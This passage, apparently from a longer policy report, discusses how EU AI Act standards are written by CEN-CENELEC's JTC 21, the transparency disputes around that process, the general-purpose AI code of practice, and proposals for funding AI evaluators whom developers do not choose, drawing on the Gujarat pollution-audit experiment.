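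The Republicans who cut the funding complained of political bias in the programmes and did not object to NPR's testing of chatbots. A broadcaster can therefore lose the means to test AI because of a dispute over its journalism. NPR has kept testing so far, but its 2026 test had 30 questions, and a partner wrote them. A shared project through the EBU spreads the risk. If NPR had dropped out of the 2025 study, the other broadcasters would still have had about 2,590 of the 2,709 answers.

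## European standards bodies and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Makers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data and keep the systems accurate and secure, but the Act does not say how accurate or how secure. The EU relies on two private non-profit organisations for most of that detail, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, and the texts they write can acquire legal effect.

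### How a private text gains legal effect

Since 1985 EU lawmakers have limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request.
2. A committee of experts drafts the text. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The national bodies appoint its experts.
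3. The national bodies invite public comments on the draft, a stage called the enquiry.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the text against its request and the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

Citation creates a presumption of conformity. If a company follows the cited standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard is formally voluntary because a company may prove compliance in other ways. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025, notes that in practice following the standard can be the only way to do so.

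The Commission does not write the technical content of the standards, though seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. For other laws it has often relied on outside consultants to check finished standards, but for AI it has chosen to use its own staff. About a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission concluded that it had the necessary expertise. This is a self-assessment, but in-house reviewers should help the Commission avoid NIST's mistake with the NSA's random number generator.

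### The standard on quality management

Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product and for correcting its faults. The Commission ruled that an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable because it used "risk" in a different sense from the Act and served a different purpose. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas risk under the Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights.

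JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. It went through these stages:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| February 2025 | Commission staff review the drafts and find several problems, including the level of detail |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | The draft goes to the national bodies for enquiry |
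| 11 June 2026 | The final vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The presumption of conformity begins, after citation in the Official Journal |

The two deadlines appear in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The later dates come from the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025); the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026); and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process took almost three years and five months.

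EN 18286 has given companies a presumption of conformity since October, three months after CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything". The presumption is narrow. A maker of recruitment software that follows EN 18286 is presumed to have the right procedures, but the presumption does not cover whether the software is accurate or treats men and women alike. JTC 21 is still writing the standards for those questions.

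EN 18286 also fits awkwardly with the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards. Under the checklist, standards should have clear requirements and reproducible tests, and should focus on the product rather than the competence or resources of the company behind it. A quality management standard has to cover how a company organises itself. The drafters had little choice, because Article 17 requires a quality management system.

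### Late standards and new dates

The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025 JTC 21 had missed both of its deadlines, and companies had no agreed way to show that they complied. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), the Commission proposed to apply the rules only once standards and other support tools were in place. Under that plan, slow drafting would have delayed the rules, up to a final date, so companies with staff on the committee would have had a reason to prolong the work.

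Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, cites late standards as one reason the burden on companies is heavier than lawmakers had expected. Under the consolidated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rules for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement, apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates.

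Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought itself time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much, not who writes its standards, but the point about time applies to the standards too. By October 2026 the Commission had cited only EN 18286, and the rest were unfinished. EN 18286 took a year to go from enquiry to citation. At that pace, any draft that has not reached enquiry by December 2026 will miss the December 2027 deadline, and companies need months to put a standard into practice.

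As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which also carry a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance can explain the law but does not create the presumption. The Commission's reluctance also gives JTC 21 less reason to hurry, since nobody else is preparing a text.

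The shortage of standards will matter most to manufacturers that would otherwise assess their own products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer do this without an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Only one standard has been cited so far, so no manufacturer can yet meet that condition.

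### Who sits on the committee

Drafting the AI standards involves more than engineering. As the Ombudsman pointed out in a 2025 letter, the drafters have to make broad choices about how much protection people should get. For example, NIST could measure how much face recognition errors differ between groups, but somebody else has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and in Europe the standards drafters could make that decision.

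In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a study of JTC 21's membership. It counted 143 members, 55% of them from companies or consultancies. CEN and CENELEC do not publish members' affiliations, so the group had to find them by other means. Under the two bodies' code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting must not reveal who else took part or whom they represented.

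JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness began a survey in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This may not conflict with the campaigners' count, because a different group would hold the majority if seven or eight of the consultants in that count had described themselves as independents in the survey. The campaigners want consultants to name their clients because a consultant may be working for an AI company. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check how the committee sorted its members or how many replied.

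Neither figure measures influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and propose wording, while an academic may attend only a few. The platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so an American company's employee in Dublin would appear as an Irish appointee.

CEN and CENELEC answer that the process is open. Experts join through their national bodies, anyone can comment during the enquiry, and the national bodies vote before adoption. They also say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI work, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The Commission adds that turning legal requirements into specifications requires people who know the industry, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It rejects the campaigners' proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert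 groups, because those would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

There are strong reasons to include industry engineers in standards committees, and the EBU also relied on manufacturers' knowledge when it tested codecs. The need for their expertise does not justify hiding their employers, since a committee can include experts with a stake in the outcome and publish a list of them. C2PA, an industry consortium, names the companies on its steering committee.

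### Consumer groups and trade unions

EU law recognises four organisations that represent weaker interests in standard-setting, and the EU pays them to take part. These are average yearly grants for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group that hosted EN 18286 |
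| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all the working groups |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These organisations influence the drafting. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. The convenor of the working group behind that standard came from a publicly funded body instead of a large technology company. However, small firms may have reason to prefer light rules, since many of them will have to follow the standard.

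Only the national bodies vote on the final text, so the four organisations do not decide the outcome. A trade union that loses an argument in the working group has to persuade national committees across Europe, where it may have no representative. A 2025 Commission evaluation found that the four organisations still struggled with long, costly procedures and uneven participation at national level. ETUC's grant for all its standards work is roughly what the Institute for Progress estimates one technical employee costs the US government.

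The balance is worse in ISO, whose texts JTC 21 often considers as a starting point. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this, the European Commission (2025) replied that its request to CEN and CENELEC clearly set out how European and international work should relate. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the Commission was willing to act on those provisions. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer federation BEUC, proposes letting the Commission specify that only Europeans draft a particular standard. It also proposes that a review board check that new product laws do not hand lawmaking to standards bodies.

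### Sales, secrecy and the 2024 ruling

CEN and CENELEC are funded mainly by their members' fees and EU grants, and the national members earn much of their income by selling standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, lists DIN's edition of the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. Employers usually pay for the experts' time. With costs spread this widely, no single AI developer could stop the work by withholding money. But the sales depend on copyright, so the standards bodies have a reason to restrict access to texts that help companies obey the law.

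The EU's Court of Justice limited that restriction on 5 March 2024. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The court held that cited harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure. Anyone should therefore have been able to get EN 18286 from the Commission without buying it since October 2026. CEN and CENELEC acknowledge that their sales rules are subject to the ruling. The ruling threatens part of their income, because companies have the strongest reason to buy the standards that have legal effect.

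The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It says it can refuse to release drafts, minutes and agendas because a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, and because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter, replies that the court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. The commercial argument is plausible for drafts, which resemble the standards the bodies sell, but weak for participants' names and employers, which are not what buyers want from a standard.

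The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions, which are not binding. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own rules.

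### Standards for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards on these models.

One reason for caution is that a standard can settle how to run a test only when people agree on how to measure the result. One of the four standards in the 2024 case describes how to simulate wear on coated metal before a laboratory measures how much nickel the metal releases. Laboratories that follow it should get similar results. Scores for general-purpose models are much harder to reproduce because they depend heavily on how each tester sets up the run.

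The tests also go out of date faster than the committees can standardize them, as the British institute found with its simulated attacks. A benchmark that JTC 21 chose in 2023 would have been useless by the time the Commission cited the standard.

A standard could more usefully set the testing procedure. It could require developers to keep complete logs, report how many attempts they ran, hold some test items back from tuning and name the exact version they tested. Regulators could check all of this, and different companies' results would be easier to compare. But if the Commission cited such a standard, a developer whose tests were well documented but too easy could claim a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 has the same limitation for high-risk systems, but JTC 21 is supposed to add standards on accuracy and other properties for those systems.

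### The code of practice

For general-purpose models, the EU has used a code of practice instead. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from autumn 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others contributed, and the experts held separate workshops with the model developers. The Commission published the code in July 2025.

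Drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took less than a year, about a quarter of the time spent on EN 18286. Independent experts wrote the code after hearing from the companies, whereas in JTC 21 the interested parties' own experts write the standards and must agree on them. Developers could still influence the code because its success depended on their signatures. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

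The code has less legal weight than a standard. European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool for showing compliance. The original Act let the Commission give the code "general validity" across the EU. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) reports that in February the Ombudsman asked the Commission how it would decide whether to do so. The amended article no longer gives the Commission that power, and requires it to assess whether the code covers the Act's obligations and to publish its view.

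The 2026 amendment strengthened the EU's powers over access. The AI Office can now order providers to give it access to AI systems built on their own general-purpose models and to explain how those systems work. It can inspect premises in the EU, appoint independent experts and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Neither the British nor the American institute can compel a developer in this way. But no European standard yet specifies how to test the underlying models or what score would be unacceptable.

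## Proposals for funding evaluators that developers do not choose

Evaluators need money even where, as in the EU, the law gives officials access to AI systems. Developers now choose and pay most outside testers. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

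State laws go further, but only in part. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of them. Kalkar and colleagues, who reviewed the American laws and bills, found no authority in the Illinois law to approve the auditors. It is also unclear how an auditor paid by a developer can be financially independent of it. California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency can recognise qualified evaluators, but no developer has to use one.

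The EU's code of practice asks developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The evaluators still have to pay their staff.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A company that chooses its assessor can replace a strict one, so assessors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. The best evidence that this distorts findings comes from a field experiment on factories in Gujarat, India.

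Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to arrange and pay for a yearly environmental audit. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports, but it did little checking.

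Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. For 233 plants, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Plants in the other group paid about 24,000 on average, less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
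- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants without the auditors' knowledge. The auditors reported 7% of the plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59%. The auditors also put 73% of the plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

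The four changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reductions coming from the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked in both groups. These firms reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

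Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much random assignment achieved alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, higher pay without checks could leave auditors free to take side payments, and random assignment without an adequate fee would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements.

The result may carry over only partly to AI. The colleges could repeat a reading with the same instruments, but scores for AI models are harder to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. AI auditors are not backed by a comparable threat. The old system's failure is still a warning about laws like California's, because Gujarat already certified and rotated auditors and had the power to decertify them. It lacked regular checks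 on the results and an outsider to choose the auditor.

### Four proposals

Four proposals for AI would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
| National AI laboratory | Congress, through the Commerce Department | Nobody, since the laboratory runs the tests itself | The Commerce Department, which selects the laboratory's operator |
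| Verification organisations | Companies, by law | The administrator of a common fund | A separate oversight body |
| Fund inspired by Germany's TÜV inspectors | Developers, voluntarily, with some philanthropic money | The non-profit organisation that runs the fund | Recognised accreditation bodies |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that private auditors test models, with a clearinghouse to accredit them, collect the fees and assign the work. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote it, would once have expected an independent federal agency to do the testing itself. They think recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions, have made that less reliable.

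The same argument counts against a federal clearinghouse, since officials who answer to the president could influence it too. They would at least have to pressure several private firms instead of one government office. But whoever assigns the audits could send a favoured developer to a lenient firm. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would make this harder.

The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness, because a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. The Illinois law could give developers a reason to join if the state accepted audits from the clearinghouse's firms.

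### A national AI laboratory

The other American proposal is for a new research centre that the government funds and an outside organisation runs, as contractors do at most of the Energy Department's laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends that the Commerce Department sponsor it. The main advantage is that a contractor can pay more than the civil service, though probably still less than AI companies. New PhDs who join those companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

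A pilot with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million. Because the laboratory would mostly test models that companies had already trained, it would need millions of dollars a year for computing, rather than the tens or hundreds of millions that training a large model can cost.

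The laboratory would be slow to set up. The Commerce Department's existing centre of this type, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from the first public notice to the final contract, and AI models change a great deal in that time. Such centres have also had problems with their sponsors. Critics complained of micromanagement after the Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories, and others have criticised centres that drifted beyond their original mission.

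The laboratory's proposed mission is to look for security risks in AI models and also to help the department promote exports of American AI. A report of a serious flaw in an American model would serve the first aim and undermine the second. The department could also decline to renew the operator's contract. The laboratory's money would come from outside the industry, but a government that wanted to sell the industry's products would control it.

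### Verification organisations and a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues work out the separation of payer and evaluator in most detail. An independent verification organisation, as they use the term, is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Under their plan, the law would make companies pay into a common fund in advance. An evaluation would then go through these steps:

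1. Lawmakers decide which kinds of system need outside verification, so that evaluators cannot create work for themselves.
2. Approved organisations bid by submitting a plan of the tests, with the evidence and access they would need.
3. The fund's administrator rejects bids that are technically weak, compares the cost of the rest and assigns the work. The company can object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but cannot choose another.
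4. The fund pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a good result or for finding more faults.
5. The company and the oversight body receive the full report. The public gets a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and checking corrections, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work. The oversight body would re-examine some evaluations, partly at random, and could revoke an organisation's licence. This plan is the closest of the four to what worked in Gujarat because these checks resemble the colleges' repeat readings there.

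Public statements would also prevent a developer from suppressing a result, which the American testing centre's agreements do not do. But an "overall result" can leave out important details, so the public version should at least give the number of tests and the scores.

Kalkar and colleagues point to precedents for parts of the scheme. Since 2002, US law has required public companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but the agency decides whether to approve the drugs. Neither precedent includes the scheme's central step, assigning a private assessor. The audit oversight board decides who may audit and can impose fines, but Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

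The scheme also depends on an oversight body, a fund administrator and organisations to certify evaluators, which Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge either do not exist or have no mandate for this work. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and so have an interest in a bigger market for evaluators, although their plan would put evaluators under much stricter control than they face now.

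### A fund inspired by the TÜV

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) want AI companies to act before their first disaster. Germany's TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and certify medical devices, grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person. When they made the proposal, both Koivula and Tlaie were fellows working on AI risks, Koivula at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI.

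Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. They put that spending at $19–100 billion per company, so each would pay roughly $10–50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie leave publication rules to future standards.

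A voluntary fund could start much sooner than one that needs an act of Congress, but companies could leave it at any time. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, shows how far a company can limit its own control over a body it funds. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust. The board's members have contracts with the trust, so Meta cannot dismiss them over a decision it dislikes. But the board still depends on Meta for more money when that runs out.

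Koivula and Tlaie look to insurance and liability law for a lasting incentive. If courts held developers responsible for harm, insurers could charge less to companies that passed a credible assessment. They recognise that this would be difficult, because insurers can price car crashes from long experience, while a severe AI accident could affect many countries at once.

### How much a levy would raise

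Even a low compulsory levy could change the scale of public testing. If a developer had $50 billion in yearly revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million, five times the American testing centre's allocation. The Institute for Progress estimates a cost of $350,000 per technical employee, so the levy would pay for about 140 people, with nothing left for computing. Several developers paying the same rate could fund a full national laboratory.

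The levy's weakness is that the evaluators' income would depend on the sales of the companies they assess. Suppose an evaluator reported a serious fault and this cost the developer $5 billion in sales. The levy would then bring in $5 million less, the cost of about 14 employees. The pressure would be much weaker than under a private contract, where the evaluator could lose the whole client, but the fund's managers would still benefit when AI sold well. A general slump would also cut the evaluators' income just when struggling companies had the strongest reason to save money on safety.

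Lawmakers could reduce the problem by basing the levy on average revenue over several years, or by building a reserve in good years. They could also base fees on the work involved, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, charging more for complex models and major changes. A levy on capital spending would have a different flaw, because a developer could pay less by renting computers instead of buying them.

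### What public bodies should test themselves

A pooled fund does not settle which tests private firms should run. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection systems from other fields, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Eight of the nine are American. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where accidents could badly harm outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive, and also in industries with only a few large companies. Where there were many similar products and less at stake, as with radio devices, private assessors did most of the work and officials oversaw them.

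Frontier AI has few developers and, on some views, very severe risks. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could do most audits of company management and security, as well as tests that need only prompts and answers. Public budgets and industry fees would pay for the system.

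The study roughly estimates that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this. About 1,800 American officials work on aircraft certification and only about 40 on nuclear cybersecurity, but adjusting for the size of the AI industry changed these figures to 600–900 and 1,250–2,000. The study also describes what governments do rather than what works best, so if governments had made the same mistake in several industries, the comparison would have recommended it for AI.

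*Frontier AI Auditing* is more sceptical of government testing, arguing that most governments struggle to build and retain enough expertise and to keep pace with the industry. It also rejects a purely private system and proposes that public authorities set and enforce the rules, as they do for financial audits. The British institute's record suggests that a government can run demanding tests if it pays for the staff, but few other governments have tried on that scale.

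In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest that government institutes write the tests that need classified information, alone or with contractors. Grants to outside groups suit experimental methods but give officials less control over quality.

### Cost, secrecy, staff and politics

Independent assessment costs more than the kind companies now buy. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly double the usual price, not counting the repeat readings. Kalkar and colleagues think AI companies should pay because they profit from the products and know most about the risks. A levy of 0.1% is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a fixed bill for the same test could shut out a small competitor. Kalkar and colleagues would use sliding fees and exempt low-risk uses. For example, a model might need outside verification when it screens job applicants but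 not when it drafts emails.

Developers also worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or an unreleased model. Kalkar and colleagues propose checking evaluators' security, letting them examine sensitive material only in controlled environments, and revoking the licences of any who mishandle it. A company that refused a request for information would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Nobody has yet tested how much protection is enough. The need for government secrecy is easier to exaggerate. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the work on biological risk requires no security clearance.

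The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms to assign. If only three evaluators qualified and two had ties to the developer, assigning them by lot would achieve little. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their close family own shares, and stop verification organisations from selling advice to the companies they assess. These rules would shrink the pool at first. The fund would therefore also pay for training, but it would have to compete with the companies and any new national laboratory for the same few experts.

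Central assignment could also take too long. Leading developers release a model about every two months, and a competition for each contract might take longer than the test. Stein and colleagues suggest framework agreements, under which a public body approves experts in advance and calls on them as needed.

Political control is a danger for any scheme that depends on the state. Even a dedicated source of income, such as the BBC's licence fee, does not remove it, because ministers set the amount. Kalkar and colleagues, who suggest shielding the oversight body from politics, admit that political and ideological bias among evaluators is harder to detect than a financial interest. They also cite the Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution with money from both the government and the car industry. Separate committees, independent of the funders, oversee and review its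 research. If one funder withdrew over a finding, the institute would still have the other's money.
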